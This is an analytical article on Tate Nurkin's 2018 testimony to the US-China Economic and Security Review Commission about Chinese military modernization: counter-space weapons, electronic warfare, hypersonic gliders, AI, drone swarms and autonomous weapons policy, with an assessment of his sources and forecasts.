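# Tate Nurkin's 2018 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission

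## The 2018 hearing, the witness and his sources

On 15 February 2018 Tate Nurkin told a US congressional advisory commission which parts of China's military build-up most threatened American military superiority, and what the United States should do about them. Nurkin was a defence analyst at Jane's, a publisher of military reference works and intelligence then owned by the data company IHS Markit. His *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Nurkin, 2018) lists five areas of concern: artificial intelligence (AI), unmanned systems such as drones, counter-space weapons, electronic warfare, and missiles with manoeuvring warheads. Counter-space weapons destroy, blind, jam or hack satellites. Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or detecting radar and radio signals, and protecting one's own. The missiles include hypersonic ones, which fly at more than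 five times the speed of sound. Nurkin also raised China's methods of acquiring foreign technology, which he called an enabler of its modernization.

Nurkin thought the United States still led overall. He thought the most immediate dangers came from weapons aimed at the satellites and signals that American forces depend on, and he expected AI to matter most over the following 15 to 20 years.

### The Commission and its hearings

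Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission) in October 2000. According to its *About Us* page, the Commission monitors and investigates how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, and reports to Congress every year. Its subjects include military affairs. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three of its 12 members, for renewable two-year terms.

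The Commission can make recommendations, but it cannot pass laws, move money in the defence budget or give the Pentagon orders. It holds hearings to gather information from outside experts, and the commissioners then choose what to put in their annual report. A witness who proposes something therefore has to persuade the commissioners, who then have to persuade Congress.

Nurkin testified at "China's Military Reforms and Modernization: Implications for the United States", the second hearing in the cycle leading to the 2018 annual report. The transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Military Reforms and Modernization* (2018), lists ten witnesses on three panels. The first panel covered national priorities, the second the individual services, and the third what China's modernization meant for the United States and its partners. Nurkin opened the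 third panel and had seven minutes to speak before questions. His fellow panelists were Jacqueline Deal, president of the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence research firm in Washington, and Kathleen Hicks of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, who had held senior Pentagon posts under President Obama. Deal spoke about American operations in the region and Hicks about allies.

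This hearing is easily confused with one that the Commission held a year earlier. *Hearing on China’s Advanced Weapons* (2017) took place on 23 February 2017, with the same two co-chairs, Carolyn Bartholomew and the former senator James Talent. It covered hypersonic missiles, directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), counter-space weapons, unmanned systems and AI, which is nearly the same list as Nurkin's. Nurkin did not testify at the 2017 hearing. The nine witnesses were James Acton, Andrew Erickson, Mark Stokes, David Chen, Richard Fisher, Timothy Grayson, Todd Harrison, Elsa Kania and Kevin Pollpeter. The study that Nurkin was then leading for the Commission also came out under almost the same title as the 2017 hearing.

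Bartholomew opened the 2018 session by saying that the earlier hearing had examined the weapons, and that this one would examine the reform of China's forces and its effect on weapons programmes. Much of the day therefore went to organisation and people, where China looked weaker. Talent said in his opening remarks that Beijing knew its forces still lagged behind America's in military culture and operational effectiveness. Michael Chase of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told the second panel that Chinese military writers understood their shortage of well-educated personnel, but he could not say how long it would take to fix.

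The Commission had given Nurkin the narrower task of identifying the "outputs and enablers" of China's modernization that posed the most consequential threats to US military capabilities, and recommending in general terms how to reduce the risk. Because he was asked about threats, his statement should not be read as a full assessment of China's military strengths and weaknesses. He discusses at length what Chinese weapons might do but says rather little about whether Chinese crews and commanders could use them well.

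### Nurkin and the Jane's report

According to the Atlantic Council's biography, *Tate Nurkin*, he spent twelve years at Jane's, partly as a manager of its defence and security consulting practice. The Atlantic Council is a think tank where he later became a fellow. In 2013 he became the founding executive director of Jane's Strategic Assessments and Futures Studies Center, which analysed geopolitical competition, future military capabilities and the arms industry. Before Jane's he had worked on modelling, simulation and wargaming for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and had also worked for the contractor SAIC. A profile from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, also titled *Tate Nurkin*, lists nearly 25 years of experience designing wargames and scenario exercises. His background is therefore in analysing how military competitions might unfold rather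 than in weapons engineering.

In March 2018, within weeks of the hearing, Nurkin left to found OTH Intelligence Group, a defence research and consulting firm. The study on which his testimony drew (the Jane's report from here on) came out after he had left. Bartholomew had introduced him as lead author of an "excellent forthcoming report", and the Commission released it on 10 May 2018, with Kelly Bedard, James Clad, Cameron Scott and Jon Grevatt as contributors. The Commission's press release, *China's Advanced Weapons Systems* (2018), gives the main findings. OTH later prepared a study of Chinese remote sensing for the Commission, which published it in December 2024.

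The footnotes to Nurkin's written statement cite newspapers, Jane's own magazines, Chinese state media, US government reports and public speeches by American officials.

The Chinese government publishes strategy papers and technology plans, state companies show new designs at trade fairs, and American officials sometimes confirm a missile test to the press. From open sources like these, an analyst can show that a programme exists, often who runs it, and roughly how important the leadership considers it. It is harder to establish how a weapon would perform against an enemy who is fighting back, or anything that China has chosen to hide.

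In July 2017 China's armed forces held a parade, and the state news agency Xinhua published an English-language article solely about the 16 items of electronic warfare equipment on display. Nurkin told the commissioners that this was "a conspicuous call out" and, taken with other evidence, a sign that China was giving electronic warfare priority. That is a reasonable reading, but the article is no evidence of whether the jammers work, and a state news agency has its own reasons for wanting foreigners to think that they do.

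On the theft and purchase of technology, Nurkin cited a US Defense Security Service report that gives figures by region, not by country. He therefore used the figures for East Asia and the Pacific to stand for China, an assumption he called reasonable in a footnote. It probably is, but the region includes other countries with an interest in American technology, and the report doesn't count them separately.

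Nurkin acknowledged the general problem in his statement, quoting Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who had warned in 2017 that there were many advances in rivals' weapons that "we won't see until we fight them". Asked how to measure the effect of US policy on China, Deal said this would take open sources and probably classified tracking as well.

The Commission attached a disclaimer to the press release, saying that it had posted the Jane's report to help the public understand the issues and that posting it "does not necessarily imply an endorsement" by the Commission or any commissioner. Bartholomew was speaking for herself when she offered praise at the hearing.

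The Jane's report and the testimony also differ in what they cover. The report examined counter-space weapons, unmanned systems, manoeuvring warheads, directed energy weapons and electromagnetic railguns (guns that fire a projectile using electric current instead of explosive), as well as AI. The testimony gives electronic warfare its own heading but discusses directed energy under other headings. It mentions railguns only as something the United States might build to shoot down missiles.

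The report ranked counter-space as China's highest priority, while Nurkin's written statement put AI at the top of the list of American concerns. These rankings are compatible because the report also projected that AI and autonomous systems would become China's main priority in the long run. But quoting "the top threat" from either document is unclear without stating the period it covers. The report estimated that the United States had at most a decade to develop responses to the weapons it described.

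### Three transitions

Nurkin began with the force that would use these weapons, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which comprises all of China's armed forces, including its navy and air force. He described the PLA as going through three linked transitions at once, each with its own strategic aim.

In the first shift, the PLA was turning from the defence of land and territory towards the sea, so that China could manage the "near seas" and, in time, waters further out. Nurkin thought this shift the most immediately relevant to the United States. Both the old posture and the new rely on what American planners call anti-access/area denial, the use of weapons and tactics to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or limit what they can do there. This suits a country facing a stronger navy that has to come from far away. China does not need to match the US fleet ship for ship if it can make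 the waters near its coast too dangerous for aircraft carriers, or cut the links distant forces use to find targets and communicate.

The second transition was from a regional force to one that could operate far from home. China had acquired interests well outside East Asia and wanted to be able to protect them. As evidence, Nurkin cited more frequent deployments to the Gulf states and Indian Ocean ports, and China's first overseas military base, in Djibouti on the Horn of Africa. This goal conflicts somewhat with the sea-denial mission because both draw on the same budget. Keeping an enemy away from the coast requires missiles, submarines and sensors close to home, while sending forces abroad requires large ships, supply lines and friendly harbours. Nurkin acknowledged tensions and varying priorities in China's programmes and said denial was still the more urgent task, but he did not try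 to settle how Beijing would divide its spending.

The third transition, in the nature of warfare itself, was from what the PLA calls "informatized" warfare to what it calls "intelligentized" warfare. Informatized warfare depends on networks, sensors and fast communication, and Nurkin wrote that the PLA had been building itself to fight in those conditions for more than a decade. Intelligentized warfare is shaped by AI and autonomous systems, meaning machines that can sort information or act with little or no human direction. Software then makes some of the decisions that people make in informatized warfare using information from the network.

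Nurkin expected the newer capabilities to supplement the older ones at first and to supersede them over roughly two decades, which would put the end of the process in the late 2030s. He cautioned that the underlying technologies were still in development and testing. He also wrote of China reaching the "commanding heights" of this kind of war by the start of the 2030s. The two dates are consistent if China aims to be ahead well before the change is complete.

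He often called intelligentized warfare "cognitive warfare", a confusing choice because other writers use that phrase for attempts to influence what people think. Commissioner Dennis Shea asked him what it meant, and whether they were "talking about terminator and driverless tanks". According to the Commission's transcript, Nurkin described three uses of AI, none of them about persuasion: helping analysts sort a growing volume of intelligence, running groups of drones that work together, and carrying out strikes with reduced human control.

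### Four contests

Besides the transitions, Nurkin listed four areas in which Chinese and American forces were competing directly. He argued that the balance within and between these areas would determine how far the United States and its allies could pursue their interests in the Western Pacific.

The United States had long been dominant under the sea. China was adding submarines, networks of underwater sensors, unmanned underwater vehicles and other means of hunting submarines, while the American fleet of nuclear-powered attack submarines was heading into what Nurkin, citing a Congressional Research Service report, called a "valley", a period in which the navy would have fewer boats than it needed. He expected the test of US undersea control to begin in the mid-2020s. This forecast was the easiest in his framework to put a date on, partly because submarines take so long to build that a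 shortage is visible years ahead.

The contest between missiles and missile defence depended on numbers and cost as well as technology. China was building more anti-ship missiles, with better accuracy and longer range, and could fire them from several directions at once to overwhelm a fleet's defences. Interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it are expensive. Nurkin told the commissioners that the United States needed something with a low cost per shot, or the attacker would keep the financial advantage. He expected two decades of measure and countermeasure, also involving Japan and South Korea.

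Modern forces use satellites to communicate, navigate, gather intelligence and find targets. Nurkin therefore considered control of space nearly essential both to American operations in the region and to China's efforts to prevent them. America's large satellite network was a strength, but heavy reliance on it made it worth attacking.

The last of the four was the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries radio, radar and data links. He wrote that the United States had operated there largely unchallenged for most of the previous 15 years, but China now had new organisations, doctrine and equipment for contesting it. Losses here would also affect the other contests, because a ship's missile defence depends on radar and a satellite is of little use to a unit that cannot receive its signal. China is vulnerable too, because a missile fired at a moving carrier needs sensors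 to find the ship and a link to pass on its position, and both can be attacked.

Nurkin's list of priority threats has entries matching three of these contests but none for the undersea one, although he expected it to test the United States within a decade. He discussed it briefly under unmanned systems, saying that cheap underwater vehicles could help China watch for American submarines.

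## Near-term threats in space, electronic warfare and hypersonic weapons

Nurkin thought AI might give China a lead in the 2030s, but he saw a more immediate danger in weapons that attack C4ISTAR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). American forces rely on satellites for much of this work, and Nurkin called the denial of US space assets "the ultimate game-changer and game-leveler in military capabilities".

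He also called this denial asymmetric, and the argument depends on that asymmetry. If both countries lost their satellites, China would probably suffer less in a war near its own coast, because it could use buried cables, ground radars and aircraft flying from nearby bases instead. A Chinese squadron in the Indian Ocean couldn't rely on these. So the asymmetry should shrink as China sends forces further abroad, and Nurkin wrote that China would need control of space to project power globally.

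### Counter-space weapons

Nurkin credited China with "demonstrated capabilities" in four categories:

- Direct-ascent weapons are missiles that climb from the ground and hit a satellite. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites this way in 2007.
- Co-orbital weapons are spacecraft that approach a satellite in orbit and then damage, seize or jam it.
- Directed energy weapons use lasers or microwaves to blind a satellite's sensors or damage its electronics.
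- Cyber attacks break into a satellite or the ground systems that run it. Nurkin wrote that hacking could disable satellites for several minutes, "or perhaps longer".

Besides reach, a commander choosing among these weapons would consider debris and the risk of being identified. A missile strike scatters debris that endangers everybody's satellites, including China's, and the launch is hard to hide. A laser that dazzles a camera for a few minutes leaves no debris and perhaps no proof of an attack. Nurkin's list omits the cheapest method, jamming the radio link between a satellite and its users, which he treated as electronic warfare. The list's only footnote cites the Commission's own 2015 annual report, so this part of his testimony partly repeated the Commission's earlier findings.

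Nurkin quoted a warning from Major General Nina Armagno of the US Air Force that by 2025 Russia and China would be able to "hold at risk" every American satellite in any orbit. He took the quotation from a report by the analyst Steve Lambakis.

That date has passed, but the forecast is still hard to judge, because holding a satellite at risk means being able to attack it, and no state had shot down another's satellite by the end of 2025. The claim about "any orbit" was the boldest part. Many imaging satellites fly a few hundred kilometres up, but many communications and missile-warning satellites sit at about 36,000 km, where a missile from the ground takes hours to arrive. In January 2022 the Chinese spacecraft Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite at roughly that height and towed it away. A live satellite might be harder to catch, but the capability looks real, at least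 against one target at a time.

The claim about "every" satellite is much harder to defend. Nurkin mentioned American work on small satellites and on spreading functions among more of them, and SpaceX has since put thousands of communications satellites into low orbit. An attacker would run out of missiles before destroying them all. Jamming and hacking scale better. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network without affecting the satellite itself, and some customers lost service for weeks, so Nurkin's "several minutes or perhaps longer" was, if anything, an understatement for cyber attacks.

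### The Strategic Support Force and electronic warfare

Jamming does more damage when it coincides with a cyber attack and a missile strike, and Nurkin thought the purpose of the Strategic Support Force was to coordinate such attacks. China set up this new branch of the PLA at the end of 2015 to handle electronic warfare, cyber operations and space, and it reportedly had the same standing as the army, navy, air force and missile force. Nurkin's evidence was thin. He relied mostly on press articles by the journalist Bill Gertz, used the word "reportedly" in two consecutive sentences, and cited one piece whose headline said that the force "remains an enigma". According to its transcript, the Commission had assigned another witness that day, John Costello of the New America Foundation, to explain why China had created the force and how it might help the services fight together.

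The doctrine behind it was "integrated network electronic warfare". Nurkin took his definition from Michael Raska, a scholar in Singapore, who described it as combining cyber operations, electronic warfare, control of space and physical strikes to create "blind spots" in an enemy's command and surveillance systems. Under this doctrine, an attack on a carrier group might start with an intrusion into its supply network, followed by jamming of its radars and satellite links so that missiles would arrive while these were impaired. The jamming would only have to work for a few minutes, which is less demanding than controlling the spectrum permanently.

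The 16 items of equipment in the July 2017 parade included two models of reconnaissance vehicle that listen for enemy signals, a Y-8 aircraft fitted for jamming, and a group of drones that Xinhua said could "paralyze and suppress" early-warning and command systems. The mix of vehicles, aircraft and drones suggests that China wanted to jam from many places at once. Nurkin added that China had used directed energy to jam or dazzle other systems, but his footnote cites a *Popular Science* article about defending against drones, and small drones are far easier targets than satellites or warships.

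China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024. Its space and cyber branches became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the military's networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, China's top military command, chaired by Xi Jinping. Nurkin had thought that creating a single force accelerated China's challenge. Its breakup after about eight years suggests that the single headquarters had not worked as Xi hoped, although Beijing never fully explained the decision. The units and their equipment survived, and a shorter chain of command might make them more useful. Changes in how the military is organised are therefore weak evidence of its fighting power.

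### How a manoeuvring warhead defeats missile defence

An ordinary ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts. Gravity largely determines the rest of its path, so a defender who tracks it briefly can calculate where it will be and send an interceptor to that point. A manoeuvrable re-entry vehicle is a warhead that can steer after it re-enters the atmosphere, so the defender can't rely on that calculation. Steering also lets it follow a moving target such as a ship.

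Nurkin discussed two kinds of Chinese weapon that work like this. The first is the anti-ship ballistic missile, which threatens aircraft carriers at long range. Two of these, the DF-21D and DF-26, were already in service in 2018. The second is the hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead that a rocket releases and that then glides unpowered to its target. In *China's Advanced Weapons*, his statement to a Commission hearing the previous year, Acton (2017) explained that the two kinds are ends of one spectrum. The more lift a re-entry vehicle generates compared with its drag, the further it can glide.

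A glider also flies lower than a ballistic missile, so radar on the ground detects it later and the defender has much less time to react. A ballistic missile with a range of 1,800 km climbs to roughly 400 km, where a radar at sea level could in principle see it from about 2,200 km away. A Chinese glider reportedly stayed at 60 km in a 2017 test. At that height, the curve of the Earth would hide it from the same radar until it was within about 870 km.

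Nurkin concluded from this that gliders "would eliminate the reliability of existing missile defense systems". Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had given the commissioners a more qualified answer. He expected gliders to do well against area defences, which protect large territories and must intercept missiles early, because gliders are hard to track early in flight. But air resistance slows a glider throughout its flight, and it may be moving more slowly than an ordinary warhead when it arrives. He thought gliders would probably do somewhat worse than the ballistic missiles China already had against point defences such as Patriot, which protect a single base or a small cluster of targets and intercept missiles at the end of their flight.

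This is a serious problem for Nurkin's argument, because point defences matter a great deal to the American and allied forces in the western Pacific that he was worried about. Acton saw a new kind of threat only in a conventionally armed glider that could reach the continental United States, and he thought China would find one difficult to build. If China simply put its existing glider on an intercontinental missile, the heat alone would almost certainly destroy the glider.

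### Counting the tests

Nurkin told the Commission that China had tested its DF-ZF glider seven times, six of them successfully. Acton also counted seven tests, and explained that China usually announces zones before a launch for pilots to avoid because of falling debris. Outsiders can work out the planned flight path from these zones, but not whether the test worked. There was better evidence for the August 2014 test, because photographs on Chinese social media showed rocket wreckage and orange clouds of unburned fuel near a hot spring resort in the Ordos Desert, outside the announced zones.

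Acton thinks the count of six successes in seven tests may well be right, but an outsider would also need to know what China was trying to achieve. If its engineers wanted the weapon to land within 50 metres of a target and it missed by 10 km, they might record a failure, while a foreign observer who saw it fly the full distance might record a success.

Nurkin's count of flights was out of date by the time he testified. The Diplomat's *Introducing the DF-17* (2017), published some weeks before the hearing, described two further flights in November 2017 that used a new missile, the DF-17, with a glider designed for it.

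| Date | Planned or reported distance | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2014 | 1,750 km | DF-ZF |
| 7 August 2014 | 1,750 km | DF-ZF; probable failure |
| 2 December 2014 | possibly 1,750 km | DF-ZF; no debris zones announced |
| 7 June 2015 | 1,750 km | DF-ZF |
| 20 August 2015 | 2,100 km | DF-ZF; possible turn before impact |
| 23 November 2015 | 1,250 km | DF-ZF |
| 22 April 2016 | 1,250 km | DF-ZF; same path as the previous test |
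| 1 November 2017 | 1,400 km | DF-17; reportedly hit "within meters" of its target |
| 15 November 2017 | not reported | DF-17 |

The DF-17 details came from one anonymous US government source. CSIS's *China Tests New DF-17 with Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* gives the same figures for the flight on 1 November and seems to add no independent evidence. But the source also said American intelligence expected the missile to be ready for initial use around 2020, a prediction that could later be checked. Nurkin said China's glider might not enter service until the late 2020s, and gave no source for the date.

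The anonymous source was right. China displayed the DF-17 at its National Day parade on 1 October 2019, and Neon Vagabond's *DF-17*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes it as the country's first operational hypersonic weapon. The Pentagon later dated its fielding to 2020. Nurkin underestimated how quickly China would move, though a witness asked about threats might be expected to exaggerate them. His error is hard to explain by when he wrote, since his footnotes include articles from as late as 5 February 2018. He may have carried the passage over from the research for the Jane's report, most of which was done in 2017.

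The United States was slower to field hypersonic weapons. The US Army planned to field a ground-launched glider, now named Dark Eagle, in 2023 but missed that date, and the United States still had no hypersonic missile in service at the end of 2024.

### Whether gliders reward striking first

Nurkin argued that gliders make a crisis more dangerous. If a government believes it cannot stop a missile in flight, it has a reason to destroy the launcher before it fires. The other side knows this, so it has a reason to fire before it loses the launcher. This reasoning depends on what governments believe about gliders, so the danger could exist even if Acton was right about Patriot. Nurkin referred to the "perception" that gliders are unstoppable and allowed that defences might come later.

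This argument is weaker when gliders are compared with the missiles China already had. It had many ballistic missiles that could threaten American bases and ships, and these created the same pressure to shoot first. Gliders would make matters much worse only if they could get through defences that stop the older missiles, which Acton doubted for the western Pacific. The effect also depends on the warhead. A nuclear-armed glider that can get past American defences helps China keep its ability to retaliate, which Acton thought would preserve the existing balance. According to The Diplomat, American intelligence expected the DF-17 to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An American strike on its launchers, meant to protect a carrier, might therefore destroy nuclear weapons and look like the start of a much larger attack.

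Besides cheaper interceptors, Nurkin proposed "left of launch" measures, which stop a missile before it leaves the ground. Some of these could be covert, such as sabotage by hacking, but others would amount to the kind of pre-emptive attack he warned against.

### What American officials' warnings prove

In June 2017 China claimed to have overtaken the United States in integrated electric propulsion, in which a ship's engines generate electricity for both its propellers and its weapons. Nurkin dismissed the claim as "apocryphal" and thought it neither surprising nor necessarily worrying. He and his contributors were a little more generous in the Jane's report, writing that such claims were "likely overstated" but reflected China's growing confidence in its industry (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Rapidly accelerating Chinese weapons tech*, 2019).

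Similar statements from American officials did worry Nurkin. In January 2018 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "We have lost our technical advantage in hypersonics." William Conley, a Pentagon official responsible for electronic warfare, had spoken in June 2017 of "twenty-five years of inattention" to his field. Nurkin took both remarks as signs that China and others had caught up with the United States or edged ahead.

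Nurkin discounted the Chinese boast, and he should have applied some of the same discount to the American officers' admissions. Senior officers compete for money, and a lost lead is a good argument for a bigger programme. The Pentagon published its budget request for 2019 three days before the hearing. There is still a case for taking the admissions seriously, because senior officers see classified intelligence and do not usually like to advertise weakness to an opponent.

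Conley's remark, as Nurkin quoted it, is about American neglect, not how good Chinese jammers are. Selva did compare the two countries, though he added that the United States had not yet lost "the hypersonics fight". He also said that China was willing to spend "tens to hundreds of billions" of dollars, a range too wide to be a very useful estimate.

Flight tests are a better check on Selva's claim. Less than a year earlier, Acton had concluded that China's programme looked "significantly less advanced" than the American one. No Chinese glider test had covered more than 2,100 km, while the US Army's Advanced Hypersonic Weapon had flown 3,800 km and generally manoeuvred more. The DF-17 test of 1 November 2017 covered only 1,400 km, so it gave no sign that China had caught up in range. But China was now testing a missile it meant to deploy, and the United States had no equivalent. Selva was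 right if "advantage" meant being closer to a usable weapon, but the public evidence did not show that China had better technology.

### The ranking and the ten-year window

The Jane's report ranks Chinese priorities as outsiders inferred them, with counter-space first for now and AI and autonomous systems later. A high rank does not mean that a programme works best. According to the Commission's press release, however, the report said that the breadth and depth of China's counter-space programme could weaken the American satellite network or cut off access to it within a decade.

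Jane's based its warning of "only a decade at most" on how mature some of the Chinese weapons already were. Counted from publication in May 2018, the time to develop new capabilities and concepts in response runs out in May 2028. Jane's assumed that the United States still had an overall advantage and could keep it with enough spending, often at a high level. But a single deadline is a crude measure for so many programmes. China had a glide vehicle in service about two years into the period, when the American response was still in testing. In space, it is difficult to name any event that would show that the time to respond was running out.

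## Artificial intelligence, drone swarms and autonomous weapons

Nurkin put AI at the top of his list because it might let China shift the competition to an area where the American lead in conventional weapons would matter less. Better missiles and jammers help China only in existing areas of competition. He told the commissioners, borrowing a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, that China was skating to where the puck would be in 15 years.

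Nurkin said the United States still led in AI in 2018, "especially in core concepts", but he would not dismiss the prospect that China would catch up and then overtake it in military uses over the next decade or more. The forecast therefore extends to at least 2028, and it concerns military applications, which can lag a long way behind research. Three months earlier, Elsa Kania, a witness at the Commission's 2017 hearing, had made a more guarded prediction in *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) that primacy in AI could remain contested between the two countries.

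### China's advantages in AI

Some of the advantages Nurkin listed for China were domestic: an active research community, huge amounts of data, fierce competition among technology companies, and state funding and direction. Others depended on ties abroad, because Chinese companies had research centres and contacts in Silicon Valley, China was recruiting its nationals back from American companies and universities, and its market was attractive enough that Western firms would form joint ventures and share data they collected there.

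Washington could restrict the advantages China drew from abroad, and later restricted some of them. The data advantage is also limited to certain tasks. Deal pointed out that China was already combining AI with facial recognition to watch its own population. A large collection of face photographs helps with that but is little use for recognising submarines, which requires sonar recordings that China may not have. Nurkin's list omits advanced computer chips, which later became the main target of American export controls.

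Nurkin accepted that concerns about the quality of Chinese AI research were legitimate. In the Jane's report, he and his contributors wrote that only 30% of the citations of Chinese AI papers were not self-citations, against 62% for American papers. Raw citation counts therefore overstated China's influence. He still thought that influence was growing, and quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who called Chinese authors "a significant force in AI". Lee by then ran an investment firm with a stake in Chinese technology, so he was not neutral, though few people would now dispute his claim.

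### The plan, the drone test and the missile

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017 that aimed to make the country the world leader by 2030. Nurkin noted that the third stage, from 2025 to 2030, included military and national security applications. The plan is good evidence of what the leadership wanted but much weaker evidence of what China would achieve, since governments often miss their targets. Its goal for 2025 was for some Chinese technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level. China has arguably met that goal, because the best AI models that anyone can download are now Chinese.

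Nurkin's second piece of evidence was a flight of 119 networked drones in June 2017 by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. It broke the world record set by the United States in October 2016, when three fighter jets released 103 small drones over California. In the Commission's transcript, Nurkin describes the Chinese drones as a commercial model that CETC had adapted, and the test as a "kind of rudimentary technology demonstrator". That description seems right, because the flight showed that CETC could keep many small aircraft communicating with one another but did not test them against jamming or attempts to shoot them down.

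Nurkin read too much into a remark about missiles. In August 2016 Wang Changqing, of a state-owned missile maker, told the newspaper *China Daily* that future cruise missiles would have a very high level of AI and automation. Commanders would be able to control them in real time, to fire and forget them, "or even to add more tasks to in-flight missiles". Nurkin took adding tasks to mean that a missile would adjust its own targeting and route without human guidance. But Wang described commanders adding the tasks. That requires a radio link and a missile that can accept new instructions, and the US Navy's Tomahawk had had both since 2004. Wang may have had more in mind when he mentioned AI, but he was also promoting weapons that did not yet exist.

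### How a swarm works

A drone swarm is a group of linked drones that divide tasks and adapt together without a human steering each one. In Nurkin's account, some would carry cameras and others weapons or jammers. Some would serve only as decoys to make the enemy switch on its air defence radars. A radar gives away its position when it transmits, so other drones, or missiles fired from a distance, could then attack it. If the enemy shot down a camera drone, another drone would take over its job.

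Air defences can track and engage only so many targets at once, and they hold a limited number of missiles. Planners in 2018 were thinking of swarms of hundreds of drones, which could exceed both limits. The defender would also have trouble deciding which drones mattered, particularly if the swarm changed its plan in flight while jamming the links between radars and launchers.

Swarms also have weaknesses. The drones have to communicate, and a defender can jam those links too. Each drone could carry enough software to continue alone, but the group would then lose some of its coordination. Small drones also have short ranges and light warheads. These limits matter less in a land battle or a strait than in the open Pacific, where an American carrier might be hundreds of kilometres away.

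### The cost of shooting drones down

Nurkin's written statement illustrates the cost of defending against drone swarms with a quotation about $45,000 missiles, which are a bargain against an $18 million Reaper drone but poor value against a small commercial drone with "102 other drones flying the same mission". He credited the quotation to *Popular Mechanics*, but his footnote cites a *Popular Science* article about the American swarm of 103 drones.

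Nurkin used different figures when he spoke. He said that nobody would always want to fire an SM-6, a ship-launched interceptor, at an unmanned system. In the Commission's transcript, his next sentence breaks off after "It's a four million, $5 million interceptor--a $40,000." The $40,000 was probably the price of the drone that the SM-6 would destroy, but it could be the price of one of the cheaper interceptors he had just been talking about, which the American company Raytheon was developing with foreign partners.

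If so, the defender spends 100 to 125 times as much as the attacker on each drone. A swarm of 119 would cost $4.76 million, and shooting it down with one SM-6 per drone would cost between $476 million and $595 million. Navies often fire two interceptors at a target to be safe, which would double the defender's cost. A single American destroyer could not carry enough SM-6s, since it has at most 96 launch cells and fills some of them with other weapons.

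This arithmetic makes the defender's position look worse than it is. A captain would use guns, jammers or cheaper missiles against small drones where possible. A drone that can fly far out to sea and damage a warship may cost much more than $40,000. The defender should also compare the cost of the interceptor with what it protects, and a destroyer costs about $2 billion and carries about 300 people.

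Cheap drones have still proved expensive to defend against. From late 2023, American destroyers in the Red Sea fired missiles costing around $2 million each at drones that cost a small fraction of that, launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Ukraine has since improved this cost ratio by bringing down Russian drones with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Nurkin's general recommendation to seek a low cost per shot has held up better than his examples of how to achieve it, which were mostly railguns and lasers.

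### Autonomy under water

A drone in the air can usually refer decisions to a human operator by radio. Radio hardly penetrates sea water, so an underwater vehicle has to use sound, which travels at about 1.5 km per second. Over 15 km, a message and its reply take 20 seconds, and the link carries data too slowly for live video. Nurkin said that a vehicle would need to determine on its own whether an object on the seabed was a submarine or a refrigerator, and then act.

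In 2018 China's surface and underwater drones were less mature than its drone aircraft. Kania (2017) told the Commission in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that the PLA had a range of drone aircraft but had fielded few underwater vehicles and was only starting to experiment with them. Nurkin reported a state-owned company's plans for four uncrewed surface vessels, for work ranging from surveying to hunting submarines. He also thought that underwater vehicles would join the "Great Undersea Wall", a network of sensors that China was building to keep American submarines away from its coast.

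China has made progress since then. It paraded large underwater drones through Beijing in September 2025, and *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026) reported a world-record underwater swarm of 116 vehicles. Like the 119-aircraft swarm in 2017, this record shows that a team can coordinate many machines, but finding a quiet submarine in deep water is a different and much harder problem.

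### Would China accept weapons that the United States would not?

Commissioner Shea asked whether an authoritarian country would approach this kind of warfare differently from a democracy. In his answer, Nurkin distinguished semi-autonomous strikes, where a human chooses the target and the weapon finds it even if it moves or hides, from autonomous strikes, where the weapon also chooses the target. He thought the United States had more or less settled on semi-autonomous strikes. He said some authoritarian governments might not feel bound by the principle that humans should be involved in the decision to kill other humans, and that this could give them a tactical advantage.

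Deal made a stronger claim, saying of the Chinese that "they will not have those kinds of ethical debates," according to the Commission's transcript. She argued that China had no just war tradition and was culturally more comfortable with robots. She also argued that its leaders trusted ordinary soldiers less, so they would welcome weapons that did not depend on a pilot's loyalty.

Her claim about tradition is wrong. Mencius and the followers of Mozi argued about when war was justified more than two thousand years ago. Her prediction that there would be no debate also appears to have been wrong. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, reported that Fu Ying, a senior Chinese diplomat, had said China wanted a leading role in creating norms to reduce the risks of military AI. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank privately supported something like arms control for military robots, though he thought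 it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. These statements are evidence that China is debating the issue, but they aren't evidence that it is exercising restraint, because diplomats and scholars have reasons to sound responsible when they talk to foreigners.

China's official support for a ban on autonomous weapons is limited. In April 2018, two months after the hearing, its delegation at the United Nations supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined them very narrowly. Among other conditions, the weapon must be impossible to stop once it has started, and few armed forces would want such a weapon.

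American policy was also looser than Nurkin suggested. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review by senior officials for certain systems, but it does not ban weapons that select their own targets. Nurkin's written statement lists "autonomous weapons" among the five AI priorities in the Pentagon's strategy of the time. Hicks, who had appeared on the same panel, became deputy secretary of defense and in August 2023 launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely to counter China's advantage in numbers.

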